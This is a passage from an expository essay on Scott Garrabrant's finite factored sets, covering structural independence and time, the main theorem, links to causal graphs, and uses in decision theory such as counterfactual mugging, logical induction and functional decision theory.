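### Two coins and four worlds

Suppose someone tosses two coins. The possible worlds are HH, HT, TH and TT, with the first coin's result written first. Garrabrant represents a variable as a *partition*, a division of the worlds into groups so that each world belongs to exactly one group. Three partitions matter here:

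- X, the first coin: {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}
- Y, the second coin: {HH, TH} and {HT, TT}
- M, whether the coins match: {HH, TT} and {HT, TH}

A *factorization* is a set of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that choosing one group from each always leaves exactly one world. X and Y form a factorization. Choosing "first coin heads" and "second coin tails", for example, leaves only HT. X and M form another, because the first coin and whether the coins match determine the second coin. Y and M likewise form a third. All three partitions together do not form one, because choosing heads for both coins and "no match" leaves no world. The only other factorization of the four worlds has a single factor, the partition that puts each world in its own group.

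The number of worlds always equals the product of the number of groups in each factor. A set of seven worlds therefore has only the single-factor factorization, while a set of six has 61 and a set of twelve has 13,638,241. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not list these numbers, and he added them in 2021.

A factored set is a set of worlds together with one of its factorizations. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that together fix its value. It depends on the factorization:

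| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | Y | X and Y |
| X and M | X | X and M | M |
| Y and M | Y and M | Y | M |

Two variables are *structurally independent* (Garrabrant's term is "orthogonal") if their histories share no factor. If the factors are X and Y, the coins are structurally independent of each other, but neither is structurally independent of M.

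Histories also define an order called *structural time*. One variable is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history also has at least one more factor. In the first row, each coin is strictly before the match. If we think of the factors as sources of randomness that we learn one by one, we always know the first coin by the time we know whether the coins match.

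Structural time can differ from clock time. If someone tosses the first coin an hour before the second, it still isn't structurally before the second, because the second doesn't depend on it. A perfectly reliable photograph of a coin has the same history as the coin, so neither is strictly before the other. Garrabrant shows that X is before Y exactly when everything structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X, which gives a definition of the order that doesn't mention factors. He thinks this way of understanding time also makes sense outside factored sets.

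### Accidental independence

Structural independence is stricter than statistical independence. In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with two fair coins, X and Y. X is statistically independent of whether the coins match. But if the factors are X and Y, the history of X overlaps with the history of whether they match, so the two are not structurally independent.

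Let p and q be the probabilities that the first coin lands heads and tails, and r and s the same for the second. The coins match with probability pr + qs, and both land heads with probability pr. For X and M to be independent, we need

pr = p × (pr + qs)

Since q = 1 − p, this holds only if r = s or the first coin always lands the same way. The independence of X and M therefore relies on the second coin being exactly fair. If it lands heads 51% of the time, the coins match 51% of the time when the first lands heads and 49% when it lands tails. (Garrabrant and colleagues mistakenly make the first coin unfair instead, which would leave X and M independent.) X and Y, by contrast, stay independent however biased the coins are.

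### What conditioning changes

Suppose we learn that the coins match, which leaves only HH and TT. Knowing either coin now tells us the value of the first. If either coin alone could serve as the first coin's history, there would be no single smallest set of factors.

Garrabrant avoids this with a second requirement. If a new world combines the candidate factors' values from any one of the remaining worlds with all other factors' values from any other, it must also be one of the remaining worlds. He calls the operation that builds the new world a chimera function, because it fuses parts of different worlds.

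If we take the first coin from HH and the second from TT, we get HT, which we have already ruled out, so neither coin alone meets the requirement. Given that the coins match, each coin's history contains both coins, and the coins are no longer structurally independent. The match acts as a collider, like the smoke alarm that linked burnt toast to a failing battery.

Learning something can also make a history smaller. Once we know that the first coin landed heads, only the second coin matters to whether they match, so the history of M is just Y. Mixing HH and HT gives only HH or HT, so the second requirement holds. The first coin's history is now empty because its value can't vary.

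Two variables are structurally independent given a third if their histories share no factor under any of the third variable's values.

### The main theorem

A probability distribution *factorizes* over a factored set if it makes the factors independent, so that each world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. Garrabrant's main theorem is that, for any variables A, B and C on a finite factored set, A and B are structurally independent given C exactly when they are statistically independent given C in every distribution that factorizes over the set.

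One direction is fairly simple. If the histories of A and B share no factor given some value of C, then A and B depend on separate sets of factors. The factors were independent before C was known, and the requirement about mixing worlds means that learning the value of C doesn't link the factors in A's history to factors outside it. The two sets therefore remain independent, and so do A and B.

For the other direction, Garrabrant turns events into polynomials. He treats p, q, r and s as symbols, multiplies the symbols for each world, and adds up the worlds in the event:

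All four worlds: pr + ps + qr + qs = (p + q)(r + s)

First coin heads: pr + ps = p(r + s)

Coins match: pr + qs

The way a polynomial splits into a product of smaller polynomials shows which factors the event links. The first polynomial splits into one for each coin, but pr + qs can't be split, because knowing that the coins match makes them dependent.

Let a, b and c be values of A, B and C. A and B are independent given C if, for all such values,

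P(a and c) × P(b and c) = P(a and b and c) × P(c)

If this holds in every distribution that factorizes, the two sides must be the same polynomial, because their difference is zero throughout a region and therefore zero everywhere. Polynomials split into irreducible parts in only one way, much as whole numbers split into primes. Each irreducible part of the polynomial for c corresponds to a group of linked factors, and it must divide one of the two polynomials on the left. Garrabrant shows that this division holds either for every value of A or for every value of B. In the first case, A doesn't depend on that group given c, and in the second B doesn't, so no factor can be in both histories.

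The matching coins show how the equation fails when histories overlap. Let a be "first coin heads", b "second coin heads" and c "the coins match". The left side is pr × pr and the right side is pr × (pr + qs). They differ by pr × qs, which is zero only if one of the coins always lands the same way.

Garrabrant and colleagues later strengthened the theorem by showing that an independence is structural if it holds throughout any region of the factorizing distributions, however small. An arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can therefore destroy any accidental independence, such as the one between a fair coin and the match. This gives researchers a reason to treat the independences they observe as structural, much as they assume faithfulness for graphs. The assumption can still be wrong in a particular case, such as when the coin is exactly fair.

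### From causal graphs to factored sets

D-separation has a similar theorem, due to Judea Pearl and Christopher Meek. Two sets of variables are d-separated given a third exactly when they are independent given the third in every distribution that fits the graph. According to *Temporal Properties of Conditional Independence in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025), a computer can check d-separation in polynomial time, so the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. Histories are instead defined over whole worlds, and the number of worlds grows quickly, passing a million with only twenty coins.

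Garrabrant and colleagues derive the theorem about d-separation from their own by converting graphs into factored sets. For each variable, they create one factor for every combination of values of its direct causes. The factor records which value the variable would take in that case. For the kitten graph, K ← T → I (petting, parasite, illness), with the same invented numbers as before, the factors are:

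| Factor | Probability that its value is 1 |
|---|---|
| T | 20% |
| K if T = 1 | 80% |
| K if T = 0 | 20% |
| I if T = 1 | 90% |
| I if T = 0 | 10% |

The five factors are independent and produce 32 worlds. Each world specifies whether you carry the parasite and what you would do with and without it. In each world, the value of T determines which K factor gives the value of K.

The history of K contains T and both K factors, and the history of I contains T and both I factors. These histories share T, so petting and illness are dependent. Given T = 1, K depends only on "K if T = 1" and I only on "I if T = 1". Given T = 0, each depends only on its other factor. Petting and illness are therefore structurally independent given T, which agrees with d-separation. T is strictly before both K and I, and neither K nor I is before the other.

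Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every causal graph, nodes are d-separated exactly when they are structurally independent in the converted model, and that one node is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly before the other in that model.

Structural time has no counterpart to a direct cause. This may be an advantage, because whether a cause is direct depends on the choice of variables. Garrabrant hopes that an order based on ancestry could eventually describe continuous time, where another event can always occur between a cause and its effect.

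The factors play the same role as the background variables of a structural causal model. *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025) also adds such variables to a given probability distribution. A factored set keeps these independent sources but doesn't single out any list of variables computed from them.

### A list and its mean

*Factored Space Models* restates the theory in terms of a *factored space model*, which consists of a factored set and a function that gives what an observer would see in each world. Any function of the worlds counts as a variable, so a list of numbers and its mean are variables in the same sense. No causal graph can represent all the independences among such a list, its mean and a noisy reading of the mean.

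Suppose the list has two independently drawn numbers. There are then three factors, the first number, the second number and the noise.

1. Given that the mean is 3, the history of the list contains both numbers, because mixing (2, 4) with (1, 5) can give (2, 5), whose mean is 3.5. The reading now varies only with the noise. The histories don't overlap, so the list and the reading are structurally independent.
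2. Given the list, the mean can't vary and has an empty history. It is therefore structurally independent of the reading.
3. If nothing is known, both numbers are in the history of the reading and in the history of the list, so the two are dependent.

The model can represent all three facts because structural independence doesn't obey the intersection axiom, which d-separation obeys but probability distributions can violate. Structural independence does obey composition, another rule that probability distributions can violate. Under composition, if A is independent of B and of C, then A is independent of B and C together.

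| | Statistical independence | D-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Can fail | Always holds | Can fail |
| Composition | Can fail | Always holds | Always holds |

Garrabrant and colleagues use a secret message to show how composition can fail. Someone encrypts a string of bits by flipping those where a random key has a 1. You can't learn anything about the message from the key or the encrypted text alone, but you can read it if you have both. In a factored space model with the message and the key as separate factors, the message and the encrypted text are statistically independent, since neither gives you information about the other. They are not structurally independent, though, because that requires that no source of randomness affect both, and the encrypted text depends on the message.

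### Inferring which variable came first

The main theorem lets Garrabrant use independences in data to work out the order of variables. In his simplest example, the observer sees only two bits, X and Y. Suppose they occur with these frequencies, which are invented:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 27% | 3% |
| X = 0 | 7% | 63% |

X and Y are dependent, but a causal graph with only these two nodes can't show which came first, because X → Y and Y → X can each produce any joint distribution over two bits.

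Let M be whether the bits are equal. They are equal 90% of the time for both values of X, so X and M are independent. Y and M are dependent, because the bits are equal about 79% of the time when Y is 1 and 95% when Y is 0.

Garrabrant proves that X is strictly before Y if X is structurally independent of M and M isn't constant:

1. Y and M together determine X. Every factor in X's history is therefore in the history of Y or of M.
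2. X and M have no factors in common, so all of X's history is in Y's history.
3. X and Y together determine M, so by the same reasoning all of M's history is in Y's history.
4. M varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so X is strictly before Y.

In one explanation of the data, X travels over a line that flips one bit in ten and arrives as Y. The proof covers every factored set that could produce these independences, including those with hidden factors.

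However, it assumes that the independence between X and M is structural. Y could have come first if X was a noisy copy of Y, with an error rate of about 21% when Y is 1 and 5% when Y is 0, but almost any small change in those rates would make X and M dependent.

Even if the assumption is correct, X might not cause Y. X could be a perfect copy of some earlier bit and Y an imperfect copy of the same bit. The history of Y would then include everything in the history of X, but changing X would not affect Y, and Y might even have been recorded first.

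Causal graphs can find the same order if someone thinks to add M as a third node. The only graph without hidden variables that fits the independences is then

X → Y ← M

A factored set has the advantage of automatically including M and every other function of the two bits. Adding all of these functions to a graph would bring back the problem with exact relations. Garrabrant and colleagues also mention an earlier method by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens that uses independences between functions of variables, but it applies only to two binary variables.

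Garrabrant thinks the same calculation could help identify natural concepts. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with number and colour chosen independently. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, we could instead call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Number and colour each come strictly before the distinction between grue and bleen, so in one sense they are more basic.

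Garrabrant's second example adds another bit, Z, that depends on X and M only through Y. The independences then imply that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z. The observer can distinguish eight worlds, but his model has twelve, because its third factor has three possible values: set Z to 0, set it to 1, or copy Y. An observer who sees Y = 0 and Z = 0 can't tell whether Z was set to 0 or copied from Y.

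The method fails when both coins are fair. X, Y and M are pairwise independent in that case, but any two of them determine the third, so composition prevents a factored set from representing all three independences. At least one of the independences must be accidental, but the probabilities aren't enough to determine which. Garrabrant says his approach has no reasonable way to handle a uniform distribution over four worlds.

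### Finding an order by computer

A problem with two bits is simple enough to work out by hand. Three bits give eight worlds, which have 4,140 partitions, so there are about 71 billion ways to ask whether one variable is independent of a second given a third. Garrabrant did not have an efficient method for larger problems.

He also left open whether the general problem is decidable, meaning that some program could always determine whether a given order follows from a given list of independences and dependences. A program could check every factored set up to a certain size, but a larger one might still provide a counterexample. Some maximum size must be enough for any given set of observable worlds, since only finitely many patterns of overlap between histories are possible, but the program would need a way to calculate that size. Searching for proofs like the one above could confirm some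 orders but might miss others. In a discussion titled *Using finite factored sets for causal representation*, a commenter reported writing up a result on decidability, but no published proof appears to have followed.

Garrabrant suggests that an observer may be able to infer order even without independences. Suppose a model has three binary factors and the observer can distinguish six worlds. Three numbers determine the factors' probabilities, but specifying an arbitrary distribution over six worlds takes five. The model therefore allows only a small part of the possible distributions, and data that fall in that part could be evidence for it. He doesn't develop the idea into a method.

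### Infinite sets

Garrabrant proves his main theorem only for finite sets, and he gives an example in which it seems to fail for infinite ones. In the example, each coin in an infinite sequence is a factor. One variable records whether all the coins land heads, and another whether they all land tails. Both variables depend on every coin, so they should not count as structurally independent. But all the coins can land heads with positive probability only if they are increasingly biased towards heads as the sequence goes on, and likewise for tails. The coins can't be biased both ways, so at least one of the two events always has probability zero. An event with probability zero is independent of everything, so the two variables are statistically independent in every distribution that factorizes.

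The definition of history also fails for some variables, such as whether infinitely many coin flips produce a finite number of heads. No single coin is needed to determine the answer, but ignoring all of them leaves it undetermined, so there is no smallest sufficient set of factors. If we defined the history as the intersection of all sufficient sets, it would be empty, and the variable would be structurally independent of itself. Garrabrant wonders whether this might even be desirable, because by Kolmogorov's zero-one law the event has probability 0 or 1 whenever the coins are independent.

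He conjectured that the main theorem holds for finitely many factors, even if each has infinitely many values. In *The fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces*, Matthias Mayer presents the theorem for all measurable spaces with finitely many factors. Measurable spaces are the usual setting for probabilities over infinite sets. Another follow-up, *Countably Factored Spaces*, uses compact metric spaces to extend history, structural independence and time to infinite sequences of factors.

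Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) gives a more general account of which independences follow from the independence of a family of random quantities. He starts with one probability distribution and considers only others that give probability zero to every event with probability zero under the first. In the example of the infinite coins, this rules out "all heads" and "all tails" in advance, so the independence of the two variables is no longer surprising.

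These extensions matter for applications because many measurements are continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues have in mind problems such as inferring the positions of objects from an image's pixels, where the causal variables are unknown functions of the data. But they contribute definitions and theorems, and there are still few practical tests. The discussion of causal representation includes the question of whether an algorithm based on factored sets could learn about objects from video or find concepts inside a language model, but it reports no attempt to build one.

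## What factored sets say about choosing, observing and counterfactuals

Garrabrant told Filan that for at least three years, much of his research had aimed to remove the loops that appear when agents reason about their own choices. Inferring causes from data was not his main reason for developing factored sets. He also uses them to define what an agent observes and to test whether "if I did this" has a definite meaning. These applications are more tentative than his theorems, and he thinks it very likely that some will turn out to be dead ends.

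### Forecasts that come before the choice

An agent chooses an act because of what she expects it to lead to. MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), which Garrabrant wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agency as time travel for this reason, since an agent allows the future to affect the past. Filan illustrates the resulting loop with the game of Go. What will happen after a move shapes what the player expects, his expectation leads him to make the move, and the move affects what happens:

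what happens → expectation → move → what happens

Garrabrant thinks the loop comes from confusing an effect with an abstract copy of it. A Go player may foresee that a group of stones will survive without foreseeing every later move. His move comes after this abstract copy of the outcome but before the full course of the game.

In a factored set, one variable is coarser than another if the other determines its value. Garrabrant proves that the coarser variable is never later than the finer one, because any factors that fix the finer variable also fix the coarser one. The coarser variable's history is therefore contained in the finer one's.

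Suppose a driver always takes whichever of two roads is clear. The factors are which road is clear, which lane she feels like using and how the traffic lights change.

| Variable | What it records | History |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The road she will arrive by | Clear road |
| Choice | Her road and lane | Clear road, lane |
| Journey | Her road, lane and time of arrival | Clear road, lane, lights |

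Each history contains all the factors in the one above it, plus one more. The forecast is therefore strictly before the choice, and the choice is strictly before the journey, even though the forecast is about the journey. The theorem guarantees only that the forecast is no later than the journey. Whether the forecast is also before the choice depends on the factors.

This case is hard to represent in a causal graph. The journey determines the forecast, so the obvious arrow points from the journey back to the forecast. A theorist could instead draw a path from the forecast to the journey, but MIRI's post points out that she could then add a second copy of the forecast, computed from the journey after it ends. The two copies always have the same value, so she could swap them.

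Perfect copies can't be swapped in a factored set, because they are the same partition of the worlds. Garrabrant doesn't think there is anything real about variables beyond the information they contain, and he told Filan that this may be his deepest disagreement with Pearl. A defender of causal graphs can reply that the copies still differ physically, since changing the driver's mind before she leaves could change her route, while altering the record afterwards could not. A factored set that treats the two as one variable can't express this difference.

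Filan also objects that forecasts can be wrong, in which case they are not functions of what happens. Garrabrant replies that exact relations can hold in a useful high-level model even if they don't hold in the world, as when we assume two calculators will agree. He concedes that a noisy forecast may not come before the effect in this way.

### Predictors and programs that read each other

On this view, the original version of Newcomb's problem contains no loop. Garrabrant told Filan that if the predictor is infallible, a single variable represents what the agent does, and it affects both whether the box is filled and which boxes the agent takes. The problem seems circular only because this logical order conflicts with clock time. MIRI's post allows for both orders. Someone simulating every atom has good reason to put the filling of the box first, but the agent made of those atoms shouldn't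 decide as if she were helpless.

A real loop can arise if the agent can simulate the predictor and see a forecast of her own act. The forecast is then part of her reasoning, so it can't include every step of that reasoning. Garrabrant concludes that the forecast must be a coarser description of what she does, and can therefore come earlier. This doesn't help with the contrary agent, who does the opposite of whatever she sees forecast. Even a coarser description has to be true of her act, and she makes any forecast she sees false.

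MIRI's post gives a harder example, in which two programs play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem shows that they both do:

1. Suppose PA proves that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too.
3. So if PA proves that both cooperate, they do. PA can follow this argument.
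4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both cooperate, and they do.

Each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's. We could use a different causal order for each program, but Garrabrant thinks the loop is important to the structure. He suggests that an abstract proof of cooperation comes before the detailed runs of both programs. But he doesn't construct a factored set for this case, and it isn't obvious how to. Whether Peano arithmetic proves something is a fixed mathematical fact, and a variable that never changes across worlds has an empty history. To give the proof a more informative place in the order, the model would need worlds in which mathematical facts differ.

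### Doing without a shared clock

John Wentworth's *Against Time in Agent Models* (2022) also gives up a single timeline but keeps the graph. It starts with two computer processes that share a database. Each process performs its own two steps in a fixed order, but either process may get ahead of the other. If we treated steps as simultaneous whenever their order isn't fixed, both steps of the first process would be simultaneous with the first step of the second, and therefore with each other, even though one follows the other.

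Wentworth concludes that time in such systems is a *partial order*, in which for some pairs of events, neither comes before the other. He represents an agent and its environment as an acyclic graph of many local computations and treats part of the graph as the agent. This avoids the assumption that the agent and its environment take turns updating.

Structural time is also a partial order, but Garrabrant derives it from the factors, whereas Wentworth's order comes from the graph. Removing the shared clock also leaves open where to put an agent's coarse model of her own future. One commenter on *Against Time in Agent Models* questions whether the graph is an ordinary causal model. In a causal model, a variable depends only on its direct causes and independent noise, while the database's contents depend on which process writes first.

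Another commenter describes a loop that does come from the level of description. Two numbers, X and Y, start at 0. One program sets X to 1 and then reads Y, while the other sets Y to 1 and then reads X. On some computers, both programs can read 0. If every step happened at a single moment, the first program would have to read Y before the second set it, and the second would have to read X before the first set it. Together with the order of steps inside each program, this gives

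set X → read Y → set Y → read X → set X

The loop disappears in a more detailed description, because reading and writing are not really single steps.

### When an agent can assume what she sees

It seems strange to be updateless when deciding whether to take an umbrella in the rain. Garrabrant's definition of observation picks out cases where it makes no difference whether an agent conditions on what she sees. Let A be her choice, E an event and W a description of everything she cares about. For Garrabrant, A observes E if two conditions hold:

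1. A is structurally independent of whether E happens.
2. If E doesn't happen, A is structurally independent of W.

Her choice then doesn't affect whether E happens, and it makes no difference to anything she cares about if E doesn't happen. Garrabrant says she can safely assume E, which need not actually be true. A short calculation shows why. For any option a, if both conditions hold,

E[U | a] = P(E) × E[U | a, E] + P(not E) × E[U | not E]

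The probability of E and the last term are the same for every option, so the option that is best given E is also the best in advance.

Suppose the agent can see the weather, and her decision rule has two independent parts, one for rain and one for sun. The part for rain observes the rain, because it doesn't affect the weather and has no effect when the sun is out. If she can't see the weather, a single choice covers both cases. That choice also matters in the sun, so it doesn't observe the rain. Garrabrant extends the definition from events to variables. An agent observes the weather if her choice doesn't affect it and can be split into parts that each matter in only one kind of weather.

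In transparent Newcomb, condition 1 fails because the agent's response to a full box affects whether the box is full. She therefore doesn't observe the contents, as in the Cartesian frame for this problem. Condition 2 holds because, if the box is empty, her response to a full box makes no difference to what she wins.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) violates condition 2 instead. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000 only if she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money.

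Paying gains her nothing at this point. But before the toss, a rule of paying was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a rule of refusing was worth nothing. If she had known about the game, she would have wanted to bind herself to pay. Since she hears of it only after the toss, she can't do so. An updateless agent pays anyway, while an agent who conditions on tails refuses.

The agent's choice has no effect on the coin, so condition 1 holds. But her response to tails determines what she gets if the coin lands heads. She can't safely assume that the coin landed tails, even though Omega has just told her it did.

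One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* argues for paying because, if the coin had landed heads and Omega had told her that it would have given $10,000 to someone who pays, she would wish she were that sort of person. Another commenter replies with a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and will otherwise play Omega's game. A rule of paying has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950 and a rule of refusing has an expected value of p × $10,000, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33.

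An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega just because Omega turned up instead, since No-mega's payment depends on what she would do if Omega turned up. Her decision depends on how likely she thought each predictor was to begin with. If she thought No-mega was much less likely than Omega, the objection is weak.

Garrabrant's definition shows that the dispute over whether she should pay is about cases where one of the two conditions fails. It doesn't settle the dispute, because a causal theorist can still say that a person who sees a coin land tails should take that result as given.

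The kitten problem makes another drawback of the definition easier to see. Suppose the parasite influences people's decision rules, and a reliable test shows that you carry it. Your rule and the parasite share a factor, so condition 1 fails and you don't count as observing the result, even though nothing you decide can affect whether you have the parasite. Structural independence fails in the same way whether the choice affects the event, the event affects the choice, or something else affects both.

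Very weak dependence also violates the conditions. Garrabrant suggests an agent could treat independence as a simplifying assumption. Someone looking at a coin that landed heads might assume that her decision has no effect on worlds where it landed tails, even if this is only approximately true. She would still need to recognise cases like Nesov's, where a similar assumption costs her $4,950 on average.

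### Counterfactable events

Factored sets also provide a simple way to construct counterfactuals. To see what would have happened if a factor had been different, we use the chimera function to change that factor in the actual world and leave the others alone. For example, if two coins land HT, the result would have been TT had the first landed tails.

The method doesn't give a unique answer for every event. If the coins had matched, they could have been HH or TT, depending on which coin we change. An event is *counterfactable* if it carries all the information in its own history that matters to the outcomes of interest. "The coins match" fails this test if we have a bet on the first coin, but passes if we care only whether the coins match, because HH and TT are then equally good answers. Garrabrant thinks this explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't. When one is unclear,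 the event may leave out details that affect the result.

Garrabrant remarks that players with similar minds share only part of their decision process. The following example draws on that remark but is not his own. Anna and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs. Two fair coins, s and p, each come up 0 or 1. The coin s stands for the part of Anna's thinking she shares with Ben, and p for the part private to her. Anna cooperates if either coin is 1. Ben cooperates if s is 1. What would Ben do if Anna cooperated?

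| How we suppose that Anna cooperates | Chance that Ben cooperates | Anna's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Set p to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Condition on her cooperating | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Set s to 1 | 1 | 2 |

Conditioning on Anna cooperating gives Ben a two-thirds chance of cooperating, because three equally likely combinations of the coins make her cooperate, and s is 1 in two of them. Setting p to 1 leaves s alone, so Ben still cooperates half the time, while setting s to 1 makes him certain to cooperate. "Anna cooperates" is not counterfactable, because we need to know why she cooperates to predict Ben. "Anna defects" is counterfactable, because it happens only if both coins are 0. Ben then defects too, and Anna gets 1.

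### Evidential and causal choices of a finer event

Garrabrant proposes replacing any event that isn't counterfactable with a more specific event that is. "Anna cooperates because p is 1" and "Anna cooperates because s is 1" are two candidates. The more specific event must also be no later than the original. Otherwise we could choose an event that describes an entire world, including the outcome, and the answer would be whatever we had put into the description.

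Evidential and causal decision theory (EDT and CDT) can both be seen as rules for choosing the more specific event. In the kitten problem, the history of "you pet the kitten" contains three factors: whether you carry the parasite, whether you would pet the kitten if infected, and whether you would pet it if uninfected. The event isn't counterfactable, because petting the kitten leaves open whether you carry the parasite, which matters to your health.

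- *EDT* divides the event into all the combinations of these factors in which you pet the kitten. It picks one at random, using their probabilities given that you pet it. You carry the parasite in half the cases, so the risk of illness is 50%.
- *CDT* picks the event that you would pet the kitten with or without the parasite. This leaves the chance that you carry the parasite at 20%, so the risk of illness is 26%.

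These are the same figures that conditioning and intervention gave on the causal graph. Garrabrant's version of EDT needs a probability distribution as well as the factored set. His version of CDT needs a factored set built from a causal graph, so it still depends on the arrows that factored sets were meant to replace. Both versions are updateless.

The two theories agree if the event is already counterfactable. Each theory replaces the event with a more specific one that is no later, which adds only information from the original event's history. By the definition of counterfactable, that information makes no further difference to the outcomes. For instance, if a coin decides whether you pet the kitten in a randomised trial, the history of petting contains only the coin, and both theories put the risk of illness at 26%.

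Causal decision theory and EDT disagree in Anna's case. A causal theorist needs an extra factor that determines how Anna's act responds to the two coins. Normally this factor makes her cooperate if either coin is 1. The theorist sets it to "always cooperate" to evaluate cooperation and to "always defect" to evaluate defection. Ben cooperates half the time in both cases, so Anna expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. EDT gives 4/3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

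Garrabrant thinks both ways of choosing the event are wrong. He believes the right event depends on how the agent reaches her decision. If Anna's deliberation settles the value of s, she should treat Ben's act as varying with hers, but if it settles only p, she should treat his act as fixed. He expects real decisions to be partly shared and partly private, and finds it hard to say in what proportion.

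### How much of the past an event contains

A commenter objected that real events have enormous histories. Light crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, so almost anything on the planet could have influenced an event a little later. To include all the relevant information, an event's history might have to specify nearly the whole state of the world at some moment.

Garrabrant gave three replies. An agent could use a high-level model of the world, which would make histories smaller. Counterfactability could be a matter of degree, so that adding details to an event brings it closer to being counterfactable. And an agent who isn't updateless could condition on what she already knows. Two prisoners, for example, could condition on everything that happened before their captors separated them.

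The last reply can remove the dependence that made the problem interesting. If Anna learns that s is 0, only p affects whether she cooperates, so "Anna cooperates" becomes counterfactable. But Ben will then defect whatever she does, so she should defect too. If the prisoners' similar ways of thinking also date from before their arrest, conditioning on the past could likewise remove the dependence between their choices. An agent who wants to keep this dependence has to decide which parts of her history not to condition on.

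The other two replies don't specify which details she should add. Setting either p or s to 1 turns "Anna cooperates" into a counterfactable event, but the two choices give different answers about Ben. Garrabrant suggests finding the right event by looking at how the agent thinks, but he gives no rule for choosing it.

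## Inferring which mathematical facts depend on which

Functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates an act by setting the value of a logical node, but someone has to supply the arrows leading out of that node. Researchers find the arrows between physical variables partly by checking which variables are independent given which others. An agent with sensible probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved might find the arrows between those statements in the same way.

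*Operationalizing FDT*, a 2026 forum post by Vivek Hebbar, starts from the intuition that some mathematical facts cause others, and not the reverse. In Newcomb's problem, for example, "my algorithm takes one box" causes "the predictor fills the box". Hebbar thinks patterns of conditional independence are the only part of causation that matters here, and that they are enough to define the causal arrows between mathematical facts.

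Ordinary probability theory treats all mathematical statements as independent of one another, so their probabilities can't be used to infer which depend on which. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit, even if they have never calculated it. In the same way, every mathematical truth gets probability 1 and every falsehood gets 0, and a statement with either probability is independent of every other statement.

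### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a way to assign less extreme probabilities. *Logical induction* treats probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the share costs 75 cents today, the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 75% and will buy or sell at that price. The set-up has three parts:

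- A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for instance, it might list everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.
- *Traders* are programs that produce a trading strategy each day. The time they take may grow no faster than a fixed power of n.
- A *market* is a computable sequence of prices, one for each statement on each day.

A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. To check this, we value its holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far. These values must never fall below some fixed amount but be able to rise without limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the theorem is published, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A *logical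 inductor* is a market that no trader of this kind can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a computable logical inductor for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single firm, limits how much each can lose, and looks each day for prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices exist because traders must respond to prices continuously. For example, the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. Because its trades must change gradually, there is some price in between at which it does neither.

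A logical inductor can learn a pattern long before it has the proofs. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although nobody can prove this in general. For large n, the inductor's day-n prices for "the output for input n is 0", "is 1" and "is 2" will add up to about $1, even if running the program would take far longer. If the total kept coming out noticeably higher, a trader could sell one share of each, pay out $1 when the answer became known, and keep the difference. If a second program reports an error only for inputs where the first outputs 0, the inductor learns to give an output of 0 at least as high a probability as an error. For distant digits of π that it has no efficient way to predict, it gives each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of about 10%.

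A logical inductor's probabilities for unproven statements can depend on one another, which an agent needs in order to find arrows between mathematical facts. But the inductor's guarantees concern the long run, and no program can calculate in general how long it will take to become confident of a theorem. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

The guarantees don't cover impossible suppositions either. In 1993, mathematicians could say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. Once they had proved the theorem, anything followed from supposing it false. Garrabrant and colleagues think an inductor may have reasonable beliefs about such a supposition long before the proof is found, but they can't guarantee it.

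### Parfit's hitchhiker and the logical do-operator

An agent with a complete logical graph still has to know what it means to set one of its nodes. Hebbar shows this with Parfit's hitchhiker, whose driver rescues her from the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him in town. Being rescued is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs 1. The logical graph is

she reaches town ← her algorithm pays → she hands over the money

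Suppose the hitchhiker has reached town and is deciding whether to pay. If she remembers that she is in town, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 1,000, so she refuses. If she forgets it, she works out from the graph that refusing would have left her in the desert. Paying is still worth 999, but refusing is now worth 0, so she pays.

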